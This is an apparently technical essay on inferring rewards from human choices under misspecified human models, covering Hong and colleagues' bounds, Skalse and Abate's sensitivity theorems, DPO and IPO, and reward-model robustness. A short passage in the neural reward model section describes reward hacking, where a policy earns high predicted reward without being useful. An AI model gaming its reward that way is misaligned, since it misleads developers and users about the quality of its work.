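Squared distance between parameters is easy to analyse, but it usually matters more whether the learner ranks the options correctly. A learner can rank options wrongly even when its parameter estimates are close to the true values, and it can rank them correctly when the estimates are far off.

A learner that misjudges how noisy the person's choices are infers rewards that are far from the true ones but rank the options correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this for demonstrators whose choice probabilities depend on reward divided by a noise level. If the learner assumes twice the true noise, it infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, as long as the doubled values are within the permitted range. True rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0. The squared error is 5, but the ranking is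 unchanged. The scale would matter only to a system that weighs the reward against something else, such as a financial cost or a penalty for changing its behaviour.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a small distance between the assumed model and the person's actual behavior can reverse the inferred ranking. In its model, people notice some differences more readily than others. Three options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the person pays ten times as much attention when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. In one version, the person picks A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% of the time and B over C 62.2% of the time. The person therefore picks the option with the higher reward more often than not in every pair. Yet the Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison puts B first, at about 0.33, with A at 0.27 and C at 0.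 Because the log-likelihood is strictly concave, this solution is unique, and more data would not correct the ranking.

The bound holds in this example too. With the true rewards rescaled to 0.27, 0.13 and 0, which changes only their unit, the divergence between the person and the model is about 0.007. If differences in value are capped at 0.5, c is 0.078 and the bound on the squared error is 0.17. The actual squared error is 0.04, all of it from B. This satisfies the theorem but still reverses the order of A and B, because A's true lead is only 0.13. The bound guarantees the order of two options only if it is less than half the square of the true lead between them.

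### Short-sighted people and false beliefs

Two corollaries of Hong and colleagues describe human failings in more familiar terms than a KL divergence does. The person either is more short-sighted than the learner assumes or has false beliefs about what actions lead to. In both cases, the bound on the reward error shrinks to zero as the learner's assumption approaches the truth.

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, represents short-sightedness: a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of r three steps later, and the probability of choosing the later reward is a logistic function of γ³r − 1. The true r is 3. The learner assumes γ = 0.9 and searches for r between 0 and 4.

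| Person's real γ | KL divergence | Inferred r | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.0005 | 2.90 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 0.85 | 0.012 | 2.53 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.046 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.55 |

The learner interprets the human's impatience as a lack of interest in the later reward. Each additional 0.01 of error in the discount factor shifts the inferred reward by roughly another 0.1. The squared error and the divergence both grow faster than linearly. For small gaps, the divergence is proportional to the square of the difference between the two choice probabilities.

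*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a spatial version of the same mistake. A person in a gridworld, a map of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time, looks at most four steps ahead and walks to the only reward within view. A learner that assumes long foresight concludes that the more distant reward can't be worth much more. In simulations on random decision problems and a driving task, the study also compared a learner that knew the person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The error added by the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences in error between types of irrationality. It can therefore be easier to learn from a person with odd habits that the learner models correctly than from an ordinary person it models wrongly.

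Over long horizons, a small error in the learner's model of a person can produce a large divergence. If people pick each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, and the learner's estimates of those values are off by at most δ, the divergence is at most δ²/2. With rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.6 for a person whose γ is 0.5 gets long-run values wrong by at most 0.5, so the divergence is at most 0.125. If the two discount factors are instead 0.89 and 0.99, which are also 0.1 apart, the values can differ by as much as 91, and the bound is useless.

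False beliefs have a similar effect. Let η be the largest total probability that the person misplaces when predicting the result of an action. The values that guide the person's choices are then off by at most γη/(1 − γ)². If η is 0.01, this bound is 0.02 at γ = 0.5 and 0.9 at γ = 0.9, so the same one-percentage-point error can matter 45 times as much to someone who plans further ahead. These are worst cases. An error does little harm if it concerns a place the person never visits or two outcomes of equal worth.

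### Simulated pilots and ten real ones

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in a gridworld and in Lunar Lander, a continuous-control game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. In both, they simulated demonstrators with biases of the kinds described in the corollaries and varied the gap between the demonstrator and the learner's model. Errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model came closer to the demonstrator. The catastrophic behaviour of Theorem 2 did not appear with these biases. It seems to require an error that specifically hits the model's weak point, and there is no reason to expect ordinary short-sightedness or a mistaken idea of how the controls work to produce one.

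They also collected demonstrations from ten people, whose errors nobody had programmed. The results again supported the link between a more accurate human model and a more accurate inferred reward. This is a stricter test than the simulations, where the experimenters know the exact policy and can calculate the divergence instead of estimating it, as they must with real people. But ten people doing one kind of task is a small sample, and flying a simulated spacecraft has little in common with judging which of two long answers is more truthful.

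Dragan cautiously concluded from the theory and experiments that improving human models will probably improve the rewards that systems learn using them. The large-sample bound supports this for improvements that keep the curvature. In the coin-flip example, reducing the share of random answers from 10% to 5% while keeping the logistic model cuts the squared error from 0.013 to 0.003 and the bound from 0.059 to 0.015.

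## Why do other analyses find reward inference fragile?

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that when inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, arbitrarily small errors in the model of the human can lead to very large errors in the reward.

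The other analyses object to the earlier paper's assumption that there is a single best-fitting reward. They also object to its use of Euclidean distance, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still favour opposite policies. They describe strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that the paper leaves mostly unexamined.

Hong and colleagues concede some of this. They call their uniqueness assumption "rather strong" and give an example in which log-concavity fails. In a small grid, a person who goes up can later choose between two goals, so going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. If the alternative is always worth 6 and the link is logistic, the person goes up with probability 0.98 at θ = 0 and at θ = 10, but only 0.27 at θ = 5. A log-concave function cannot fall and then rise like this. The same problem can arise whenever people plan ahead, because an action's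 value then includes the maximum over several later choices.

### Comparing rewards by the policies they favour

Some changes to a reward function don't affect how it ranks policies. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. After discounting, the bonus for entering a state exactly cancels the penalty for leaving it. A third, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action without changing the expected reward. For example, a ticket that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise can replace one that always pays 5.

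*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

The STARC distance ignores all three. It compares two rewards by replacing each with the reward of smallest Euclidean length that can be reached from it by shaping and redistribution, then rescaling each replacement to length 1. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the results. It is 0 if the two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small STARC distance guarantees that a system optimising the wrong reward loses only a small share of the gap between the best policy and the worst.

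In a single choice among A, B and C, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Compared with | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.27, 0.13, 0 | 0.27, 0.33, 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The last row is Xing's example of uneven attention, where the fit wrongly puts B ahead of A. The third row compares unrelated rewards, whose standardised versions are at right angles. (The 2024 paper gives about 0.5 for such pairs, but its definition leads to 0.71.)

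Hong and colleagues compared parameters instead because a system may use the inferred reward in a new environment, and some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards. The STARC distance assumes one environment and discount factor, so it guarantees nothing about others. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee the right optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

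### Distant rewards must produce distant behaviour

Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so the learner sees the person's policy exactly and picks a reward that would produce it under the learner's model. They call the model robust to errors of size δ if every such error in the policy leaves the inferred reward within ε of the truth. They prove (Theorem 2) that this holds exactly when the model is separating, meaning any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart.

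Separation is necessary because, without it, two distant rewards, R₁ and R₂, could produce policies within δ of each other. People with reward R₁ could then act as the model predicts for R₂, and vice versa, while everyone else behaves as predicted. Nobody's behaviour would be off by more than δ, but the learner would mistake each group's reward for the other's. Separation is also sufficient, by the same argument as for the slider. The model's predictions for the true and the inferred reward are both close to the observed behaviour, so they are close to each other, and separation then implies that the two rewards are close.

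Strong log-concavity is one way to guarantee separation. If the data come from the learner's own model at θ, the large-sample derivation of the bound gives a KL divergence of at least (c/2)‖θ − θ′‖² between the predictions at θ and θ′, so distant parameters produce clearly different behaviour. The two analyses therefore rely on the same principle, but they measure distance differently and allow different sets of rewards.

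A driving simulation in *Human irrationality* shows a failure of separation. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the trajectory removed only 0.3% of the learner's uncertainty about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so that driver's trajectory removed about half of the uncertainty, provided the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned.

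### People who hardly care

Theorem 3 shows that no continuous model of behaviour is separating if the learner allows every possible reward. The noisily rational model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, is continuous in this sense.

The proof uses people who are almost indifferent. If A's reward is 0.01 higher than B's, a logistic chooser picks A 50.25% of the time, and if B's is 0.01 higher, 49.75%. The STARC distance between these two reward functions is 1, but a bias of half a percentage point is enough to turn one pattern of behaviour into the other.

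Skalse and Abate argue that excluding rewards close to zero does not help, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting choices. For instance, rewards of 10.005 for A and 9.995 for B are large, but A's lead over B is still 0.01.

A different restriction does help, although the paper does not discuss it. The analyst can remove shaping and redistribution from each reward, then require what remains to have a length between two positive limits. Different rewards in this set always produce different noisily rational behaviour. Because the set is closed and bounded, a standard continuity argument shows that for every ε there is some δ above zero for which the model is separating. In a choice between two options, for example, suppose the better option always leads by at least 1. A noisily rational person then picks it at least 73% of the time, so a bias must lower that share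 by more than 23 percentage points before maximum likelihood identifies the wrong option as better.

Near-indifference therefore seems a weak reason to distrust reward inference. A person with a lead of 0.01 loses very little if the system gets the order wrong, but the STARC distance counts this as the largest possible error because it rescales every reward to the same length. The error would matter only if the small measured lead hid a large real interest, for example because the person answered carelessly.

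### A slightly wrong discount factor

Theorem 4 is harder to dismiss because it covers every model whose predicted behavior stays the same under potential shaping of the reward, including perfect and noisy rationality, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. If the learner's assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee with ε below 0.5 is possible.

Skalse and Abate explain this with a traveller who can go straight to a destination or pass through an intermediate stop. Suppose two people both have a discount factor of 0.89 and get 0.5 from the direct route. Their rewards for the two steps of the detour are very different:

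| | First step | Second step | Detour's lead at 0.89 | Detour's lead at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Person 2 | 89 | −99 | 0.39 | −0.60 |

The two people behave identically, each taking the detour about 60% of the time, so a learner that assumes 0.90 concludes that both prefer the detour. If the learner then acts on that assumption, it serves the first person well but the second badly, because at 0.90 the second person's rewards favour the direct route.

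Acting with the correct 0.89 does not solve the problem, because many rewards fit the data equally well under the learner's assumed 0.90. One of them gives the detour −89.11 on the first step and 100 on the second. The data do not exclude this reward, yet at 0.89 it favours the direct route by 0.61.

The reversal needs very large rewards that almost cancel. With a gap of 0.01 between the discount factors, shaping must move more than 40 units between the two steps before the order changes, and with a gap of 0.001 it must move more than 400. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small gaps because it doesn't limit how large individual rewards can be relative to the differences between routes. If the analyst has grounds to cap that ratio at ten, a gap of 0.001 cannot reverse the order in this example.

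In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to similar optimal policies. They later proved that this cannot be guaranteed for all rewards, although it may still be true of most.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

Theorem 5 is the same claim about the dynamics, the probabilities of where each action leads. The cause here is S′-redistribution. In a version of the paper's example, a person walks on a slippery grid. A step to the right takes the person straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3, and the other directions work the same way.

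Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Both give the negatives of these values for movement to the left. On slippery ground, where a step to the right is equally likely to land in any of the three places, the second function also gives an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so the two lead to the same behaviour. On firm ground, the best move is right under the first function and left under the second. A learner that wrongly believes the person was on firm ground cannot infer a reward that is correct in both cases, because it sees the same behaviour in each.

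This kind of redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state s and the action, not on the next state s′. But Skalse and Abate note that the reward can still be shaped by adding the expected value of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). That expectation depends on the dynamics, so an error in them can distort the result.

### Why both sets of theorems are true

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics has a small effect on behaviour. Skalse and Abate don't dispute this, but they disagree with Hong and colleagues about the next step, inferring reward from behaviour, where the bound divides by the curvature c.

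In the traveller example, the choice depends only on the detour's lead, which is the first reward plus γ times the second, minus the reward of the direct route. If all three rewards are unknown, they can vary in two independent directions without changing the lead. The log-likelihood is flat in those directions, so c = 0 and the bound of 2/c times the divergence is infinite. If the learner instead knows that the first step is worth 0 and the direct route 0.5, but assumes γ is 0.90 when it is 0.89, it infers that the second step is worth 0.989 instead of 1, an error of about 1%.

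The likelihood is usually flat in most reward directions. With 10 states and 2 actions, a reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state has 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 entries. A noisily rational policy determines only 10 independent numbers, one for each state. The other 190 directions are shaping and redistribution, and no number of demonstrations from the same environment will identify the reward along them.

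The experiments by Hong and colleagues avoided this problem because each had only one unknown number. It was the reward for reaching the goal, between 1 and 4, in the gridworld, and the horizontal position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander. The experiments are good evidence that small errors in the human model do limited harm when the analyst already knows the form of the reward, but they did not test a learner that must work out the whole function.

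Large reward spaces also have an advantage. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that the noisily rational model infers the right optimal policies from anyone who might take any action but is most likely to take the best ones. The exact pattern of mistakes doesn't matter, as long as the learner has the right discount factor and dynamics. A learner with a full table of rewards can fit each state separately, but the Bradley–Terry fit in Xing's example must give an option the same value in every comparison, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. Restricting the reward adds curvature, but it also makes the learner less able to fit human mistakes.

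A restriction on the reward also helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Skalse and Abate give the example of restricting rewards to those attached to a single transition. Their result about discounting then no longer applies, because the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, but few people's preferences are simple enough to satisfy this restriction.

### How badly do wrong models do in experiments?

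The theorems of Skalse and Abate concern the worst case, so it matters how often ordinary errors cause serious harm. *Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, provides some evidence on this from simulated people with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates, in 20 random environments with 10 states each.

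When the learner treated these people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused a fixed planning horizon with a low discount factor, which are both forms of short-sightedness. A wrong discount factor was therefore often tolerable in these simulations, where the candidate rewards were few and bounded. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites the study as confirmation that wrong models can cause large errors and that reducing the misspecification reduces the error.

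A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its bright packaging stands out. The shopper never notices a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper prefers bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

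Simulated demonstrations in four gridworlds showed how much worse a robot performed when it was wrong about which options the person had. The median loss was zero for every type of error, but the averages differed widely. Losses were largest when the person had options the robot didn't know about and lacked the best of the options the robot assumed, with an average of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. When the robot's set contained all of the person's options and also a better one, the average was 0.23 and the maximum 1.6.

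Freedman and colleagues trace the extreme losses to demonstrations that were the best the person could give but the worst in the set of options the robot assumed the person had, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Some other errors cancelled out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the reverse, the expected loss is exactly zero.

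Such failures are consistent with the bound of two over c, because assuming the wrong set of options can be a very large error in the human model. Suppose the plain pack is better by 1, but the shopper never sees it and always buys the bright one. The logistic model gives that purchase a probability of 0.27, so the divergence is 1.3, about a thousand times as large as in the example with one random answer in ten. If the shopper overlooks the plain pack on only 5% of trips, the inferred lead is 0.82 instead of 1.

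### Overestimating how rational people are

Many models have a parameter β for how reliably the person picks the better option. A higher β means fewer mistakes. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies when data is unlimited, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that it can do considerable harm when there is little data.

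For example, suppose one of two options is better by 1, and the learner initially thinks either is equally likely to be the better one. A person with β = 1 picks the worse option 27% of the time. After one such mistake, a learner that assumes the right β still gives the truth a probability of 0.27, while one that assumes β = 10 gives it 0.00005. More answers would eventually correct the error, because the person usually picks the better option, but five answers may not be enough. A learner that assumes too low a β is only more cautious than necessary.

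In simulations with 1,000 candidate rewards, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β harmed inference more than underestimating it. Estimating β from people whose goals were already known improved inference from simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared mostly about the most intense moment, but not from simulated optimists. In a study of seven real users, estimating β improved inference from demonstrations, which the experimenters had made difficult to give. It made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly.

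One of their simulations gives Skalse and Abate's concern some support outside contrived cases. When the simulated person's discount factor was only 0.1, the noisily rational model fit the behaviour well, with a divergence close to zero. But it fit about equally well under every reward they sampled, so the learner could not identify the true one. Extreme short-sightedness was therefore enough to combine a small divergence with a large reward error, which Hong and colleagues had argued requires an adversarial construction.

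### Which setting is closer to practice?

An analyst can calculate part of the answer by listing the unknown reward parameters, computing the curvature of the average log-likelihood in every direction, and checking whether any direction is flat. A flat direction is harmless if it never affects what the system will do. Whether it does depends on where the system will act and how it will discount the future. Observing people in several environments can remove some flat directions.

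The rest needs experiments with people whose goals are known. Experimenters could assign rewards in a task with many steps and fit both a simple reward and a full reward table to the same behaviour. They could then vary the assumed discount factor and measure how much reward the resulting policies lose. If small errors in the discount factor led to large losses with the full table but not with the simple reward, that would support Skalse and Abate's view of unrestricted inference. These experiments would leave open the harder question of whether a simple reward can describe goals that nobody assigned.

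The dispute matters less for comparisons between finished answers, which developers usually use to collect feedback on language models. When a person picks the better of two responses to one prompt, no later state follows, so the model of that choice has no discount factor or dynamics to get wrong. Potential shaping reduces to adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change which response is best. Theorems 4 and 5 apply when the learner has to explain a sequence of actions, such as those of a person driving or an agent working through a task while someone corrects it.

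## Do the guarantees hold for neural reward models?

Comparisons between finished answers avoid those problems, but language-model developers compute the reward with a neural network, and the log-likelihood is not a concave function of the network's weights. The guarantees of a unique estimate and a bounded error therefore don't apply to the weights, although some of them still apply to the rewards the network produces.

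### How developers train a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers usually fit a reward model to human comparisons. They often build it from the language model that produced the answers, adding a final linear layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

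average of −log F( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where F is the logistic function, y_w is the answer that the person preferred and y_l is the other one. This loss is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood per answer with its sign reversed, so it is convex in the rewards.

The log-likelihood of a neural reward model is generally not concave in the weights. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by uv, the product of two weights, as in a network with one unit in each of two layers, and a person picks A in seven of ten comparisons. The log-likelihood is 7 log F(uv) + 3 log(1 − F(uv)), where F is the logistic function. It reaches its maximum of −6.11 wherever uv = 0.85, including at about (0.92, 0.92) and (−0.92, −0.92). If it were concave, it would also be −6.11 at their midpoint, (0, 0), but it is −6.93 there.

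This example has no false peaks. An optimiser that starts at exactly (0, 0) will stall there, but a small push that gives both weights the same sign leads uphill. A small change to the network creates false peaks. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. With such a unit, A's lead becomes v · max(0, u). This is zero for every negative u, so small changes to either weight have no effect, and the whole region where u is negative is a false peak, flat at −6.93.

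### What survives in the space of rewards

In the first example, the best weights form a curve, and the curvature along it is zero, so the bound of 2/c is infinite for the weights. But every point on the curve gives the same lead, and a system that uses the reward depends only on the lead.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. If people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, then for any reward function the learner considers,

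(its expected loss) − (the true reward's expected loss) ≥ α · (mean squared error in its reward differences).

For the logistic link, α can be half the smallest curvature on the permitted range. The inequality doesn't depend on how the network computes the reward. So with enough data and a network flexible enough to represent the true reward, the best fit gives the correct reward differences between answers that the data cover. Only the overall level of the rewards for each prompt remains undetermined, and it has no effect on the best policy.

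The constant α limits how useful the guarantee is in practice. If a network's loss is 0.001 above the minimum and no reward difference exceeds 2, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the differences is at most 0.14. If differences can reach 6, that limit rises to 0.90, and a network's rewards have no built-in range. It is also hard to measure how far the loss is above the minimum, because the minimum depends on how noisily people answer.

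The inequality also controls only an average over the training data, so a reward model that predicts existing labels well may still be unreliable on the answers that optimisation favours. An error of 3 in one comparison out of 500 adds just 0.018 to the mean squared error. Training a language model to maximise the fitted reward can then shift its output towards the answers that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about reward hacking, in which a policy earns high predicted reward without being correspondingly useful.

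### The case of fixed features

The earlier guarantees carry over if training changes only the last layer. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the reward is θ · φ(x, y), where φ lists features computed by the language model's earlier layers and θ holds their unknown weights. This is a conditional logit, so the log-likelihood is concave in θ. They fix φ to simplify the theory, and note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, could also adjust φ when training its reward model.

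Let Σ be the average of ddᵀ over the n comparisons, where d is the difference between the two answers' features. If the data cover every permitted direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ\*) ≤ C² · (k + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n).

The left side is the mean squared error in reward differences over the recorded comparisons, C is a fixed number and γ is the smallest logistic curvature on the permitted range. (Their lemma evaluates γ at a difference of LB, where L and B limit the lengths of φ and θ, but two rewards can differ by 2LB, the value their theorem for pairs taken from rankings uses.)

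A small error by this measure does not guarantee a good choice of answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. To see how this can happen in a simpler case, suppose A is the best option, C is worse by 1, and the data compare the two only once. If C wins that comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, the fit gives C the highest reward the range allows, and the system picks it. More comparisons among the other options would not prevent this.

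Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. The learner considers every θ within the error bound, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. One lucky win no longer makes C attractive, because many values of θ that give C a low reward also fit the data. In their four-option problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They caution that the algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. Developers commonly penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for that penalty.

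Later theory indicates that improving the fitting method cannot remove the need for coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. The bound depends on the number of dimensions and on how well the data cover the best policy's answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that methods that fit the policy directly to fixed data need coverage of every policy the learner might consider. Reinforcement learning that generates new answers during training needs coverage only of the best policy.

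### Fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the goal of the usual procedure, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, normally the starting model. The policy π that does this best gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

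r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Because Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Let h be the policy's log-odds for the preferred answer over the other one, minus the reference policy's log-odds. The DPO loss is the average of −log F(βh).

DPO is therefore a maximum likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model, with βh as the difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can represent every reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. If the policy were a table with one adjustable score per answer, h would be linear in the scores and the log-likelihood would be concave. In a language model the scores depend on network weights, and concavity fails for the same reason as before.

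### Pairs with unanimous answers

Preference datasets often record a single verdict per pair, so every pair is unanimous. If the network is flexible enough to fit all the verdicts, the data are separable and the loss keeps falling as the rewards move further apart. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that an infinite reward gap drives the probability of the losing answer to zero, no matter how heavily the objective penalises departures from the reference policy. The verdicts on a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree about it. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three people picked at random will all prefer it with probability 0.51.

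They argue that the usual two-stage procedure suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which underfits in practice. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the penalty still has an effect. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the loss for each comparison as

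( h − 1/(2τ) )²,

where τ plays the role of β. With only two answers, if a share p of people prefer the first, the best h is (2p − 1)/(2τ), which never exceeds 1/(2τ). The table shows the odds that the trained policy gives the first answer when β = τ = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal odds.

| Share preferring the first answer | Odds after DPO | Odds after IPO |
|---|---|---|
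| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 70% | 4,800 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 148 to 1 |

The squared loss has the same curvature at every h, so it doesn't flatten out as preferences grow stronger. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, for policies over a finite set of answers, it has only one minimum, local or global. But this loss, too, is convex in the scores and not in the network's weights.

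IPO gains this stability by giving up the Bradley–Terry model. Minimising the squared loss is equivalent to treating each verdict as a measurement, with normally distributed error, of how much better one answer is than the other, where the measured value is always 1/(2τ). With more than two answers, the best h reflects the difference between two answers' average win rates against the other answers in the data, so it can change if those other answers change.

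The limited target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference policy favours the worse answer by log-odds of more than 1/(2τ), a perfect IPO fit still ranks it higher. With τ = 0.1, for example, log-odds of 6 in favour of the worse answer fall only to 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both probabilities could fall while a third answer, absent from the data, becomes more likely.

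A penalty on squared rewards also keeps the fit finite, because it acts like a normal prior. A moderate penalty on squared weights does too, but in the example where the lead is uv, it still leaves two equally good solutions that differ only in the signs of u and v. Early stopping also keeps the rewards finite, but the result depends on where training started and when it stopped.

### Same data, different rewards

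Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much reward models trained on the same data disagree. They trained a reward model from Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma on about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine final layers beside the original one, froze the rest of the network, and trained all ten layers for half a pass through the data. The variance of an answer's ten scores ranged from 3 to 14. The difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially from layer to layer, so the layers' scores did not differ merely by a constant.

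With the rest of the network frozen, each layer's loss is convex in its own 2,048 weights, so false peaks cannot explain this disagreement. A more likely cause is that training stopped early. Where the loss has little curvature, half a pass through the data barely moves the weights from their starting values. Because the ten layers share one network, the experiment provides little evidence about how much ten fully separate training runs would differ.

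Overall accuracy can hide such differences. The test in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually requires a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models from five random starting points. Their overall scores on this test varied by only about 0.011, but their scores on one part, which the paper associates with subtle differences in preference, varied by 0.072.

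The choice of starting model has a more systematic effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Gemma and from Meta's Llama with identical data and settings. They then used each model to score every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively highly, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about love and relationships. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised.

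Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even after 100,000, a gap remained between models based on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two. One-word answers are unlike most of what people compare, so the data probably constrain the rewards for such answers only loosely. The starting model then acts somewhat like a prior, though nobody chose it for its values.

Malik and colleagues found that the origin of a reward model also affects the policies trained with it. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, and benchmark scores predicted the results well (correlation 0.87). They then used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they matched the policy's starting model and training prompts. Without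 that match, the policies performed much worse, even with some of the top-scoring reward models. This fits the theory's emphasis on coverage, because reinforcement learning changes which answers the reward model scores.

### Sensitivity to rewording

Small edits can also mislead a reward model. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, alters test prompts and answers in ways that should preserve their meaning or ranking. Leading reward models lost substantial accuracy, and some fell well below chance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts 28 kinds of these alterations and notes that some, which imitate everyday noise, may not preserve meaning perfectly, so a few of the models' changed rankings could be justified.

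Meta's researchers trained reward models to give paraphrases of an answer similar scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not directly require. If the penalty for differing scores is their squared difference, it is convex in the rewards and adds curvature in a direction where the human comparisons may leave the loss almost flat. The training also made the models more robust to other kinds of alteration. When the researchers used these models to select answers or to train a model to produce them, the results beat those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

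## Does human feedback satisfy the condition?

A reward model with a log-concave likelihood recovers the right rewards only if people answer roughly as it predicts. Finding out whether they do requires experiments.

### What log-concavity implies about behaviour

Suppose A's value rises in equal steps while B's stays the same. Under log-concavity, each step multiplies the probability of picking A by a factor no larger than the previous one. With the logistic link, the probability grows 2.5-fold when A's lead over B rises from −3 to −2, 1.9-fold from −1 to 0, and 1.2-fold from 1 to 2. The same rule must hold for the probability of picking B as A's value falls.

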